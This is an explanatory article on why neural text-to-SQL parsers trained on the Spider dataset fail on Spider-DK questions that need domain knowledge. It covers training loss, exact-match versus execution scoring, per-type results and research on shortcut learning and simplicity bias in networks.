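# Why neural text-to-SQL parsers fail to apply domain knowledge from their training data

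## What is a text-to-SQL parser, and how is it trained and tested?

A text-to-SQL parser is a model that translates a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Many people who need answers from a database cannot write SQL. Text-to-SQL parsing is a branch of semantic parsing, the translation of sentences into formal expressions that a computer can execute. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) mentions logical forms and Python code as other possible outputs.

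Modern parsers are neural networks that learn to translate questions into queries from example pairs. In *Exploring Underexplored Limitations of Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Generalization*, Gan, Chen and Purver (2021) found that the best parsers of the time often failed on questions that needed knowledge already contained in their training data. How this can happen depends on a parser's input, what its training rewards and how researchers score it.

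### One table, one question, one query

Take a database with a single table, `singer`:

| name | country | birth_date | songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odile | France | 1961-04-02 | 12 |
| Marcus | USA | 1985-11-20 | 30 |
| Inès | France | 1990-07-15 | 8 |

A user asks for the names of the French singers from oldest to youngest. A correct query is:

```sql
SELECT name
FROM singer
WHERE country = 'France'
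ORDER BY birth_date ASC
```

`SELECT` names the column to return and `FROM` the table that holds it. `WHERE` keeps only the rows that meet a condition. `ORDER BY` sorts the rows that remain, and `ASC` (ascending) puts the smallest value first, which for dates means the earliest. The database returns Odile, then Inès. With `DESC` (descending) it would return Inès first. Other queries compute a value from a column. For example, `SELECT MAX(songs) FROM singer` returns the largest number of songs, 30.

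The parser's input is the question plus the schema, meaning the names and structure of the database's tables and columns. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, write the task as

$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$$

where $q$ is the question, $S$ the schema and $\hat{Q}$ the output, the query with the highest probability given both.

To write this query, the parser has to do two kinds of matching. Schema linking matches words in the question to tables and columns, here "names" to `name` and "singers" to `singer`. Value linking matches them to entries stored in the database, here "French" to 'France'. The user never mentioned a country column, so the parser has to find it through the value.

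Neither kind of matching determines the last word of the query. The user wants the results ordered by age, but the table holds birth dates. Older people have earlier birth dates, so the sort must be ascending. If the table had an `age` column instead, the same question would need `DESC`. Choosing the right order takes domain knowledge, which is what a parser must know about a subject area to read a question correctly. Wang, Shin and colleagues (2019) had already encountered this problem in *RAT-SQL* when they reviewed their own parser's mistakes. A parser needs background knowledge to translate "older than 21" as `age > 21` rather than `age < 21`.

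### How Spider's authors collected its questions

Spider, a dataset that Yu and colleagues built at Yale, has been central to this research since 2018. It has 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries over 200 databases, in 138 subject areas that include colleges, clubs and TV shows. Eleven students spent about 1,000 hours on it.

Spider's main novelty was to keep the training and test databases separate. Most earlier datasets used a single database and were enlarged with four to ten wordings of each query. Some wordings went into training and others into the test, so a model could memorise whole queries and choose among them. In Spider, every test question concerns a database that was not used in training. The released version adds 1,659 training questions from six older datasets, for a total of 8,659 training questions over 146 databases. Another 20 databases are for development and 40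 for the test. Separating the databases made the task much harder. TypeSQL, a parser from 2018, matched the reference query on 33.0% of test questions when Yu and colleagues mixed the databases at random between training and test, and on 8.2% when they kept them separate.

The wording of the questions is less varied than the databases. For each database, Yu and colleagues asked computer science students proficient in SQL to write 20 to 50 questions, each with its query. The students worked in a web tool that showed every table's columns and contents. Reviewers then added paraphrases of some questions. The team also spelled out abbreviated column names, so that `stu_id` became "student id", and had the annotators use one query pattern where several would work. The team aimed to exclude questions that needed outside knowledge, such as one asking for the employees "who report to John", which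 requires knowing that people report to their managers.

These choices suit a dataset meant to test complex queries on unfamiliar databases, but they narrow the wording of the questions. A person looking at a column called `hometown` will ask about hometowns. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *DR.SPIDER* that most ordinary users know neither SQL nor the database. Their crowd workers reworded 100 Spider questions using a short description of each database, without seeing the schema. One worker changed teachers "whose hometown is not" a certain district to teachers "who were not born in" it.

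Some of Spider's questions also broke the ban on outside knowledge. Gan and colleagues found that the training questions involve several kinds of domain knowledge, such as how to sort people from old to young by date of birth. A parser trained on Spider is therefore exposed to such knowledge, although nobody designed the dataset to teach it.

### What the training objective rewards

During training the model receives a question, a schema and the reference query that a human wrote. Software cuts the query into tokens, short pieces such as a keyword or part of a column name. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that the reference token becomes more probable. Rafiei, Heisler and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Align with My Task?*, set this out as a formula. In the notation used above for the task,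 a single training example contributes

$$\ell = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, S, y_{<t})$$

and training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average of $\ell$ over all examples as small as possible. As before, $q$ is the question and $S$ the schema. The reference query has $n$ tokens, $y_t$ is the one at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for those that come before it. The sum runs through the query from left to right, and the model predicts each token from the question, the schema and the earlier reference tokens.

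Suppose the French singers example is in the training data and the model has reached `ORDER BY birth_date`. If it gives the correct next token, `ASC`, a probability of 0.9, that position adds about 0.11 (using natural logarithms) to the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. If it gives `ASC` a probability of 0.1, the position adds about 2.3, and the next weight update will push the probability up.

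The loss formula depends only on the probability the model gives the right token, not on how the model arrived at it. A model might favour `ASC` because the column holds birth dates and the user wants the oldest first, or because most sorted queries in its training data use ascending order. The loss on this example is the same either way. Training therefore reinforces any cue that predicts the right token, and the difference shows up only on questions where the cues predict different tokens.

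A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data because of a correlation there and fails where the correlation does not hold. Chang and colleagues note that Spider's questions closely match the names in the schemas, which leads models to rely on matching words where the task requires matching meanings. Keeping the test databases separate does little to prevent this, because the same small group of students wrote the questions for all the databases under the same instructions. A correlation in the wording of the training questions will therefore usually hold in the test questions too, so a parser that relies on a shortcut can still score well on Spider.

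### The parsers

Wang and colleagues' RAT-SQL consists of an encoder, which turns the question and schema into a joint numerical representation, and a decoder, which builds the query one grammar rule, table or column at a time. To help the network link the question to the schema, the software flags every run of one to five question words that matches all or part of a table or column name. It can also flag question words that occur as values in a column. On Spider's development questions, RAT-SQL scored 40.4% with neither kind of flag, 55.1% with name flags only, and 60.5% with both. The architecture therefore uses word overlap between question and schema by design, in addition to whatever the training data encourages.

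RAT-SQL has two variants that start from pretrained language models, which are networks already trained on large amounts of other text. RAT-SQL + BERT uses BERT, a general model of English. RAT-SQL + GAP uses a model with additional pretraining on tables and artificially generated question–query pairs (Deng, Chen and Zhang, 2022, *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL*).

T5 with PICARD replaces the special architecture with T5, a pretrained model that takes text and outputs text. Researchers fine-tune T5 on Spider, training it further on that smaller, specific dataset, so that it writes SQL as a plain string. The model can produce broken code, so PICARD, by Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021), checks the output at each step and rejects tokens that cannot continue a valid query. PICARD also rejects names of tables that do not exist, according to *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems*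 (2022). It does not help with the singers example, because `ASC` and `DESC` are both valid there.

Large language models now dominate the benchmarks. *VCoT-SQL* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) divides the systems built on them into two groups. A prompted model keeps its weights unchanged and receives the schema, the question and perhaps a few worked examples in its input. A fine-tuned model is trained further on question–query pairs, with the same kind of objective as before. The *VCoT-SQL* model is fine-tuned to write out its reasoning before the SQL, so the loss also covers the reasoning tokens.

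Since 2025 many of the strongest systems have also used reinforcement learning, which Dave and colleagues treat as a separate family. The model writes a whole query and receives a reward based on what happens when the database runs it, so it doesn't have to copy the annotators' SQL token by token. But it receives the same reward for a correct result whether it understood the question or used a shortcut that happened to work.

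### Two scores that can disagree

Exact match compares the predicted query with the reference query clause by clause and counts the prediction as correct only if every clause matches. It treats the contents of each clause as a set, so the order of the columns after `SELECT` doesn't matter. Spider's version also ignores the values in conditions. Execution accuracy runs both queries on the database and counts the prediction as correct if the results are the same.

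If a parser writes `WHERE country = 'USA'` in the French singers example and gets everything else right, the database returns Marcus, which is the wrong answer. Execution accuracy counts the query as wrong, but Spider's exact match counts it as correct because it doesn't compare values.

The opposite happens when someone asks for the oldest singer's date of birth. If the reference is `SELECT MIN(birth_date) FROM singer`, where `MIN()` returns the smallest value, a parser could just as well write:

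```sql
SELECT birth_date
FROM singer
ORDER BY birth_date ASC
LIMIT 1
```

`LIMIT 1` keeps only the first row, so both queries return 1961-04-02. Execution accuracy counts the answer as correct, but exact match counts it as an error. When Wang and colleagues examined the RAT-SQL predictions that exact match had marked wrong, they found that 18% were equivalent queries like this one.

Execution accuracy can count a wrong query as correct if it happens to return the right result. If the table held only one French singer, `ASC` and `DESC` would return the same name, and a parser with the age rule backwards would get full credit. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, measured how often this happens by making small changes to Spider's reference queries, such as swapping a comparison sign or dropping a condition. Comparing results on one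 database missed 5% of the changed queries, while comparing them on 1,000 randomly generated databases caught more than 99%. They then used a small set of these databases to check exact match on 21 parsers, and found that exact match wrongly rejected 2.5% of queries on average and 8.1% in the worst case.

Those parsers date from 2020 or earlier. With large language models the two scores come much further apart, at least in the figures of Su, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-SQL Revisited*:

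| Model | Exact match (%) | Execution accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-3B with PICARD | 71.9 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned with written reasoning | 44.7 | 82.2 |
| DeepSeek V3, prompted with three examples | 19.6 | 51.5 |

The PICARD row comes from earlier published results under a different set-up, so it can be compared only roughly with the other two. The scores in the Qwen3-8B row come from one model answering the same 2,147 questions, yet they differ by more than 37 points. A likely reason is that the model writes correct SQL in forms that Spider's annotators did not choose.

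Gan and colleagues used exact match for Spider-DK, their 2021 test of domain knowledge, while Zhang and colleagues report execution accuracy on the same test. A newer model's higher score may therefore partly reflect the change in scoring method.

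## Do parsers apply domain knowledge that was in their training data?

Parsers mostly fail to apply domain knowledge that was in their training data, if the five that Gan and colleagues tested in 2021 are a fair sample. The best of them correctly answered 98.4% of training questions that involve domain knowledge, but 27.1% of new questions that call for similar knowledge. Researchers already knew that parsers failed on unfamiliar databases, but in those cases the parsers often lacked the necessary knowledge.

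### Knowledge the parser never had

In *Exploring Unexplored Generalization Challenges for Cross-Database Semantic Parsing*, Suhr, Chang and colleagues (2020) trained a parser on Spider and on WikiSQL, a dataset of simple questions about single web tables, and tested it on eight older datasets. Researchers had previously trained and tested parsers on the same database for each of these datasets, but this parser saw none of their training questions.

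Its execution accuracy was 69.0% on Spider's development questions and 41.6% on GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography. It was 24.6% on questions about films, 0.8% on flight bookings (the ATIS dataset) and 0.5% on academic papers (the Scholar dataset). The figures for the eight older datasets cover only the questions left after the team tried to remove those that nobody could answer without examples from the same dataset.

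This test changed many things at once. The ATIS database has 32 tables, while Spider's databases average about five. The wording of the older datasets' questions is also less helpful. In 72.4% of Spider's development questions, the user names every column that a value has to be compared with, as in "live in the state of Hawaii", while the share in the older datasets ranges from zero to 32.4%.

Some phrases also have meanings that only the dataset's own examples reveal. In one dataset, a "good restaurant" is one with a rating above 2.5. In GeoQuery, the smallest city is the one with the fewest people, but the smallest state is the one with the least area, even though the state table also has a population column. A request for papers in Scholar has to return ID numbers, so a parser that returns titles gets no credit. Suhr and colleagues read 20 wrong predictions from each older dataset and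 found this sort of ambiguity about what to return in 26.9% of them.

Gan and colleagues argued that failures of this kind are to be expected. They asked five computer science graduate students to write the SQL for a GeoQuery question, "how many major cities are there?", and all five got it wrong. In GeoQuery, a "major" city is one with a population above 150,000, a figure that nobody could work out from the question and the schema. The experiment was very small, but it is enough to show that such questions exist.

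Training a parser on examples from the target database helps a lot. In *Domain Adaptation of a State of the Art Text-to-SQL Model*, Manotas, Vo and colleagues (2023) used an invoicing database in which "outstanding" stands for any of five status codes plus a condition on another column. A T5 model fine-tuned on Spider had not been trained on this definition. Its execution accuracy on the database was between 6.5% and 13.0%, depending on the set-up. After further training on 145 questions about the same database, its accuracy rose to between 52.2% and 56.5%.

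If the meaning of "major cities" was not in the training data, we can learn little about how a parser learns from its failure on the phrase, since a perfect learner would fail too. But suppose the knowledge was in the training data, and the parser correctly answers the training questions that need it. If the parser then fails on a new question that needs the same knowledge, missing information can't explain the failure. The parser must have answered the training questions using something other than the rule a person would have learned from them. This can happen because the training loss rewards any cue that predicts the next piece of the query.

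### The design of Spider-DK

To test for this second kind of failure, Gan and colleagues identified five types of domain knowledge in Spider's training questions. The examples here all come from the training set.

| Type | Wording in the question | SQL it requires |
|---|---|---|
| T1: a column left unmentioned | "Find the name of the teacher who…" | `SELECT firstname, lastname` |
| T2: a simple inference | "date of birth from old to young" | `ORDER BY date_of_birth ASC` |
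| T3: a synonym for a stored value | "in the US" | `WHERE billing_country = 'USA'` |
| T4: one word that implies a condition | "How many students got accepted after the tryout?" | `WHERE decision = 'yes'` |
| T5: a word that means something else in other domains | "with max speed higher than 1000" | `WHERE max_speed > 1000` |

T5 hardly looks like knowledge. It is difficult because "max" usually calls for SQL's `MAX()` function, but here it is just part of a column name.

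The team then took 535 questions from Spider's development set, left 270 unchanged and altered 265 to require one of these kinds of knowledge. Some changes left the correct SQL the same, such as specifying "from old to young" for "in the order of birth date". Others required a different query, such as asking for the average age of abandoned dogs instead of all dogs, which needs an extra condition.

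Gan and colleagues wanted each altered question to draw on domain knowledge that existing Spider examples already required, without becoming ambiguous. They say most of the knowledge in the new questions is similar to that in the training set. The mix of easy and hard queries is also close to that of the original development set, so the SQL is about as hard overall.

Gan, Chen and Purver (2021) slightly modified three of the databases to insert domain knowledge, and some questions involve two types of it, according to *Spider-DK*, the notes that accompany the dataset.

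All the parsers learned from the ordinary Spider training set. Each then faced three sets of questions:

- 125 questions from that same training set, chosen because they involve domain knowledge
- the 535 development questions in their original form
- the 535 Spider-DK questions

### The scores

The five parsers are three versions of RAT-SQL (plain, with BERT and with GAP) and two parsers from 2019, GNN and IRNet. GNN represents the schema as a graph, and IRNet generates a simplified form of the query before turning it into SQL. All scores are exact-match percentages.

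| Parser | 125 training questions | 535 original questions | 535 Spider-DK questions | The 265 before alteration (estimate) | The 265 after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 61.6 | 46.2 | 26.0 | 48 | 6.8 |
| IRNet | 87.2 | 53.8 | 33.1 | 61 | 19.2 |
| RAT-SQL | 93.6 | 61.1 | 35.8 | 68 | 16.6 |
| RAT-SQL + BERT | 92.0 | 73.3 | 40.9 | 85 | 19.6 |
| RAT-SQL + GAP | 98.4 | 67.8 | 44.1 | 75 | 27.1 |

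The drop from 67.8% to 44.1% for RAT-SQL + GAP understates the effect of altering the questions, because about half of the Spider-DK questions are unchanged. The published scores are enough to separate the two halves. The parser got about 236 of the 535 Spider-DK questions right, including 72 of the 265 altered ones, which leaves about 164 correct answers among the 270 unchanged questions. Those 164 should also be correct in the original set, where the total was about 363. The remaining 199 would be correct answers to the original wording of the 265 altered questions, compared with 72 after the changes.

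So the parser's score on those 265 questions fell from about 75% to 27%, and at least 127 right answers became wrong. The estimates for all five parsers assume that each parser answered the unchanged questions the same way both times. The small edits to three databases could have changed a few of those answers, but too few to matter when the falls are 40 points or more.

RAT-SQL + BERT scored highest on the original questions, at about 85%, but fell to 20% on the altered ones, where RAT-SQL + GAP beat it. Gan and colleagues took this as evidence that GAP's extra pretraining on tables helps with domain knowledge. That is plausible, but the two parsers differ by only 20 correct answers out of 265, and nobody varied the pretraining on its own. It is safer to conclude that a parser's score on ordinary Spider questions was a poor predictor of how it would handle the altered ones.

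RAT-SQL + GAP had trained on these 125 questions and their correct queries, so its score of 98.4% (123 right) shows that it could reproduce the queries, but not that it understood the questions. The score does show that the parser had fitted these examples in training. It is doubtful that GNN had, since it got only 77 of the 125 right. Its low score on new questions may be partly because it never fitted its training data very well.

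The scores differ widely by type. The numbers of questions in each type are calculated from the percentages that Gan and colleagues give, and they add up to slightly more than 265 because some questions fall under two types.

| Type | Questions | GNN | IRNet | RAT-SQL | RAT-SQL + BERT | RAT-SQL + GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 76 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| T2 | 65 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 12.3 | 20.0 |
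| T3 | 73 | 2.7 | 42.4 | 26.0 | 41.1 | 53.4 |
| T4 | 22 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| T5 | 33 | 21.2 | 27.2 | 36.4 | 30.3 | 42.4 |

No parser reached 10% on T1 or T4. The best scores were on T3, where IRNet used ConceptNet, a database of everyday word relations, to recognise the names of countries, states and cities.

### T1: when "name" means two columns

In T1, the largest type, the user asks for one thing, such as a teacher's name, that the database stores in two columns. After writing `firstname`, the parser has to choose between adding a second column and moving on to the rest of the query. If it moves on, it returns half a name and scores zero. RAT-SQL + GAP got about six of the 76 T1 questions right, and plain RAT-SQL got two.

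Whether this counts as domain knowledge is open to argument. Everyone knows that people have first and last names, but how much of a name to return is closer to a habit of the people who wrote the reference queries. Suhr and colleagues found a more extreme case in a dataset about university courses, where a request for a list of classes always returns four columns (department, name, number and semester). They considered such habits nearly impossible to learn without examples from the same dataset. They filtered out every test question whose reference query returned more than one column, which would have excluded any T1 question.

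However, the parser in that study had never seen the course dataset's conventions, whereas Spider's training questions include the teacher example and others like it. So T1 still tests whether a parser learned something from its training data, but it is less informative about reasoning than about the annotators' preferences for answers.

Some reference answers in Spider are debatable for a related reason. *R³* (2024), a system in which several language models discuss a query until they agree, missed a question about the names of car makers. The table has both a `Maker` and a `FullName` column. The system chose `Maker` and the reference query uses `FullName`, but according to the paper, either column can answer the question.

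*Text-to-(Single-or-Multi)-SQL*, a later paper by Gan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), uses a looser scoring rule that accepts any prediction covering the required information, regardless of its structure or number of queries. This rule would settle some disputes about form, but a parser would still fail if it returned only the first name when the user needed both names.

T1 accounts for only part of RAT-SQL + GAP's failure on the altered questions. If every T1 reference were unfair and the parser deserved credit for all 76 T1 questions, its score on the altered questions would be about 54%, still some 21 points below its score on the original wording. Without T1, it gets about 66 of 189 questions right, or 35%.

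### T4: when one word implies a condition

In T4 a single word in the question stands for a condition on a column that holds only two values. The average age of the abandoned dogs requires:

```sql
SELECT AVG(age)
FROM dogs
WHERE abandoned_y = 1
```

RAT-SQL + GAP left out the last line, so its query returns the average age of all the dogs. That was the correct answer before Gan and colleagues added the word "abandoned" to the question. A user would see a believable number and have no reason to suspect a mistake.

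Unlike "major cities", T4 has no hidden threshold to guess. Gan and colleagues used only yes/no columns, such as `decision`, which contains only "yes" and "no", and `abandoned_y`, which contains only 1 and 0. Someone who knows this can fill in the condition without any examples. A parser has to learn the general rule that a descriptive word can pick out one of the two values in such a column. The words change from one database to the next, so memorising "accepted" doesn't help a parser answer a question about dogs.

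The "accepted" example is harder than the "abandoned" one. "Abandoned" appears in the column's name, so a parser that matches words, as RAT-SQL does, should at least find the right column, though that was evidently not enough. "Accepted" shares no word with the column name `decision`, so the parser has to connect that column with the outcome of a tryout.

T4 is weaker evidence than it looks, because for some of its questions the parser may have lacked information about the particular database, even though its training data contained the general pattern. A parser that receives only column names and types has to infer from the name `decision` that the column holds "yes" and "no". RAT-SQL can also flag question words that match stored values, but these columns contain neither "accepted" nor "abandoned".

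T4 also has only about 22 questions, so the difference between 4.5% and 9.1% is a single right answer. The 95% confidence interval for two right out of 22 runs from roughly 3% to 28%. GNN's 8.3% doesn't correspond to any whole number of questions out of 22. It equals T4's share of the altered questions, so it may be a misprint. The T4 scores are good evidence that all five parsers did badly on such questions, but they don't show which did best.

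### Three explanations and what supports them

Gan and colleagues offered three reasons for the failures:

- Some knowledge is too uncommon in the training set. "From old to young" appears more often with an `age` column than with a date of birth, which could teach a parser to sort in the wrong direction.
- Parsers do not generalise well enough from the examples they get. The training set has many T3 and T4 questions, but it can't contain every synonym or every word that might imply a condition.
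- A parser may use one word twice, as both a column name and an SQL function. It would then turn "max speed" into `MAX(max_speed)`.

They inferred these reasons from the kinds of mistakes the parsers made, and gave examples from RAT-SQL + GAP. The paper doesn't report how often each phrase goes with each kind of SQL in the training data, and the team didn't retrain a parser on altered data to see whether the errors would disappear. The reasons fit the errors, but other explanations might too.

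The examples given for the three reasons cover T2 to T5 but not T1, which has the most questions and some of the lowest scores. Rarity could explain T1's low scores if most training questions about names involve a single `name` column, but checking this would require counting those questions.

### How far to trust the test

The small sample sizes affect comparisons between types more than the main finding. Type T5 has about 33 questions, so each one changes the score by about three percentage points, and RAT-SQL + GAP's 42.4% is compatible with a true score anywhere from about 27% to 59%. The parser's score on all 265 altered questions is much more precise, with an interval of roughly 22% to 33%. That is too far below the 75% it scored on the original wording for chance to explain the difference.

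Faulty reference queries are a larger worry, since Spider has many of them. Yu and colleagues corrected about 4% of the development examples in June 2020, but *GBV-SQL* (2025) reports a faulty question or reference query in 245 of the 1,034 development examples. *SALUS* (2026) cites a manual check that found errors in 37.7% of Spider's separate test set. *SQLoom* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) corrected 378 annotations in the training data, some of which trained parsers to write incorrect queries.

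Most of this has little effect on the before-and-after comparison. A reference query that was already wrong in the development set could make a parser lose a point under both the original and the new wording. Only errors introduced with the alterations could lower a parser's score, and they would have to affect at least 127 of the 265 questions to explain all of RAT-SQL + GAP's drop. That is very unlikely, because Fu and colleagues' parser loses at most 0.6 points on Spider-DK when scored by execution against the official reference queries. It would be hard to lose so little if half the altered questions had arbitrary answers.

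A human score on Spider-DK would still have helped show whether its questions are fair. Gan and colleagues gave the students a GeoQuery question to show that it was unfair, but they report no human score for their own questions. Giving the T1 questions to a few students would have shown how many of them return both names without being told to.

Exact match distorts the scores in both directions. Because it ignores the values in conditions, a parser that wrote `abandoned_y = 0`, and so averaged the ages of the wrong dogs, would get full credit. For this reason, Chang and colleagues consider exact match unsuitable for measuring robustness to changes in numbers and stored text. Ignoring values inflates the published T3 and T4 scores.

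But exact match also rejects correct queries written in a different form, and Yu and colleagues had already replaced it as Spider's official measure in November 2020, a year before the Spider-DK paper came out. None of the five parsers has a published execution score on Spider-DK in that paper. A later parser does have both. *RESDSQL* (2023) describes a system built on T5 that ranks the tables and columns by relevance before it writes the query:

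| RESDSQL, largest version | Spider development set | Spider-DK | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (%) | 80.5 | 53.3 | 27.2 |
| Execution accuracy (%) | 84.1 | 66.0 | 18.1 |

Changing the measure removes about a third of the fall. The comparison is rough, because the first column covers all 1,034 development questions, not just the 535 behind Spider-DK. Execution accuracy also counts some wrong queries as correct because they happen to return the right rows. Even so, if the parser did as well on the 270 unchanged questions as on the whole development set, it got slightly under half of the altered ones right. The 2021 scores probably exaggerate how badly parsers did, but the drop is large under either measure.

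The hardest weakness to quantify is the lack of a control. Altering a question to require domain knowledge also makes its wording less like that of Spider's questions, which tend to repeat column names. A parser might fail on "abandoned dogs" because it can't turn a description into a condition, or because it handles any unfamiliar wording badly. To distinguish these causes, the team would have needed a third version of each question, reworded just as much but requiring no extra knowledge. Without it, it is unclear how much of the well-established drop in performance comes from domain knowledge.

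This objection applies less to the age-order questions than to the others. "Order of their birth date from old to young" still names the column, so a parser that matches words can find it. The parser only has to choose the sort direction, but RAT-SQL + GAP got about 13 of the 65 T2 questions right.

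## Why does a phrase keep its usual SQL when the column changes?

To sort people "from old to young", a parser has to write `DESC` for a column of ages but `ASC` for a column of birth dates. Gan and colleagues report that RAT-SQL + GAP wrote `ORDER BY birth_date DESC` for a question that ended "sorted from oldest to youngest?", which put the youngest first.

The parsers scored too low on such questions to have been guessing the sort direction. RAT-SQL + GAP got roughly 75% of the altered questions right in their original wording. If it had written the rest of each query equally well and picked one of the two directions at random, it would have scored about 37% on the T2 questions, but it scored 20%. The other four parsers also scored well below what random choice would have given them, which suggests that the parsers had learned a rule that was wrong for these columns. The comparison is rough,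 because T2 covers simple inferences in general and the paper doesn't report how many of its 65 questions depend on a sort direction.

Gan and colleagues blamed the fact that Spider's training questions pair the phrase with age more often, but nobody seems to have published a count. The closest thing is Chang and colleagues' list of the phrases that most commonly signal each SQL keyword in Spider, which covers over 80% of cases. It has "from old to young" and "from the oldest to the youngest" only under `DESC`, and the reverse phrases only under `ASC`. This fits the claim about which pairing is usual but doesn't give the ratio.

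### Two cues that cannot be added up

With two phrases and two kinds of column there are four cases:

| | `age` column | `birth_date` column |
|---|---|---|
| "from old to young" | `DESC` | `ASC` |
| "from young to old" | `ASC` | `DESC` |

This pattern is an exclusive-or. The order is ascending when either the phrase runs from young to old or the column holds birth dates, but not both. Otherwise, the order is descending.

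Now take a very simple model that gives each phrase a score $f$ and each column a score $g$, adds the two, and writes `DESC` if the total is positive and `ASC` if it is negative. To get all four cases right it would need

$$f_{\text{old}} + g_{\text{age}} > 0 \qquad f_{\text{young}} + g_{\text{birth}} > 0$$

$$f_{\text{old}} + g_{\text{birth}} < 0 \qquad f_{\text{young}} + g_{\text{age}} < 0$$

Adding the two inequalities in the top line shows that the four scores must sum to more than zero, but adding the two in the bottom line shows that they must sum to less than zero. No choice of scores can satisfy both, so a model that adds up the cues gets at most three of the four cases right. With $f_{\text{old}} = 1$, $f_{\text{young}} = -1$, $g_{\text{age}} = 0$ and $g_{\text{birth}} = -2$, for example, it gets three right and fails only on birth dates from young to old.

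Unlike the additive model, a network with a hidden layer can compute an exclusive-or, so all five parsers could in principle have represented the correct rule. The additive model still shows how a parser would behave if it learned about the phrase and the column separately and never learned how they interact.

### An invented training set

How often each case occurs determines which cases such a model gets wrong. Suppose a training set has 100 questions of this kind. The column is an age in 90 of them and a birth date in the other 10, and each group is split evenly between the two phrases.

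Before it has learned anything, the model gives each direction a probability of 0.5. Each question then adds 0.69 to the loss (the natural logarithm of 2), or 69.3 in all. Now let the model learn the phrase rule, which ignores the column and gives the phrase's usual direction a probability of 0.9:

| Questions | Probability of the correct direction | Loss per question | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
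| 90 about ages | 0.9 | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 10 about birth dates | 0.1 | 2.303 | 23.0 |
| All 100 | | | 32.5 |

No additive model can get a loss below 32.5 on these data. A model that handled three of the four cases would answer 95 questions correctly, five more than the phrase rule, but its loss would be higher. To get five of the birth-date questions right, it has to lower the score of the whole `birth_date` column, which makes it more confidently wrong about the other five. The outcome changes if the birth-date questions are also unevenly split. With nine from old to young and one from young to old, the best additive model learns to sort birth dates in ascending order and gets only the young-to-old question wrong.

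Learning the correct rule could reduce the parser's total loss by at most another 32.5. That is nearly half of 69.3, but training minimizes the loss over the whole dataset, and the reduction averages only about 0.004 per question across Spider's 8,659 training questions.

The remaining loss also pushes the phrase's score in opposite directions. With this kind of loss, each example pushes on the model's score with a force equal to 1 minus the probability of the correct answer. Each of the 90 age questions therefore strengthens the phrase rule with a force of 0.1, and each of the ten birth-date questions weakens it with a force of 0.9. Both forces total 9, so the phrase's score stops changing. To improve further, the model must either combine the phrase with the column or handle the ten exceptions one by one.

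### Fitting the exceptions without learning the rule

A large network, with millions of weights, can easily handle the ten questions one by one, because a real question contains far more than two cues. One might be about teachers and another about gymnasts, and the network can learn to associate ascending order with the particular words and tables of each. The loss then falls almost to zero. None of those associations applies to a new database about singers, so only the phrase rule remains. A parser that learned this way would do very well on its training questions and badly on new ones. RAT-SQL + GAP did both, but nobody has examined its weights to see whether this is the reason.

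The same thing has been easier to measure in image classification. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths to tell whether celebrities in photographs were blond. Blond men were the rare group. In the group it did worst on, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of training photographs and 25.6% of new ones. Wider networks classified every training photograph correctly, but their error on new photographs in that group rose above 60%. Average accuracy improved as width increased, so anyone looking only at the average would have preferred the wider networks.

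This happened even though the training procedure gave the rare groups extra weight. The team also varied the imbalance on artificial data. Large models did worse on the minority than small ones when 90% of the examples were in the majority, but better than all the small ones when the split was even.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to large models' tendency to memorise as few examples as possible. In their artificial data, the misleading cue was much less noisy than the true one, so a model that relied on the misleading cue had fewer examples left to memorise. That account doesn't quite fit sort directions, because phrase and column together determine the direction perfectly. A parser that used both would have nothing to memorise. To explain why it learns the phrase rule anyway, we have to assume that the correct rule is harder to learn.

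### Frequency, simplicity and availability

By 2023 a good deal of research supported that supposition, most of it on images or artificial data.

How often a class appears in the training data affects how fast a network learns it. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) derives how long a simple network takes to reach a given confidence on each of two classes. If the inputs are of equal size, the time is inversely proportional to how common the class is, so the network reaches that confidence nine times as fast on a class with 90% of the examples as on one with 10%. The proof needs strong assumptions, including that all examples of a class are identical.

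They also coined the term gradient starvation for what can happen next. Training uses the gradient to adjust each weight, and an example that the network already gets right with confidence contributes almost nothing to it. Once the network gets most examples right using a common cue, it stops learning anything else from them. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proved for a simplified network that strengthening one cue can reduce what the network learns about another. In one of its examples, the network has to separate two interlocking crescents of points. If the crescents are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate them, the network learns the straight line and ignores the curve, and neither longer training nor the usual remedies against overfitting change that.

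In the invented training set, starvation affects the 90 age questions. In all of them the column is an age and the phrase has its usual meaning, so they contain information about how phrase and column combine. But the parser can already answer them with the phrase rule, so most of the signal for learning the combination has to come from the other ten questions.

Neural networks' preference for simple rules makes the problem worse. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a cue's simplicity by how few straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to use it. When a simple cue and several complex ones all predicted the label perfectly, networks used only the simple one. They did so even in a dataset where the simple cue could give at most 95% accuracy and the complex ones 100%. The invented example is similar, with the phrase rule giving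 90% accuracy and the exclusive-or 100%.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two properties that earlier work had conflated. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the right answer in the training data. Availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from its input. They built datasets with two cues and varied both properties. The network could favor a cue that was right 85% of the time over one that was right 90% of the time if the less reliable cue's signal was 64 times as strong. Linear models showed little of this bias toward available cues. One nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and it grew with depth.

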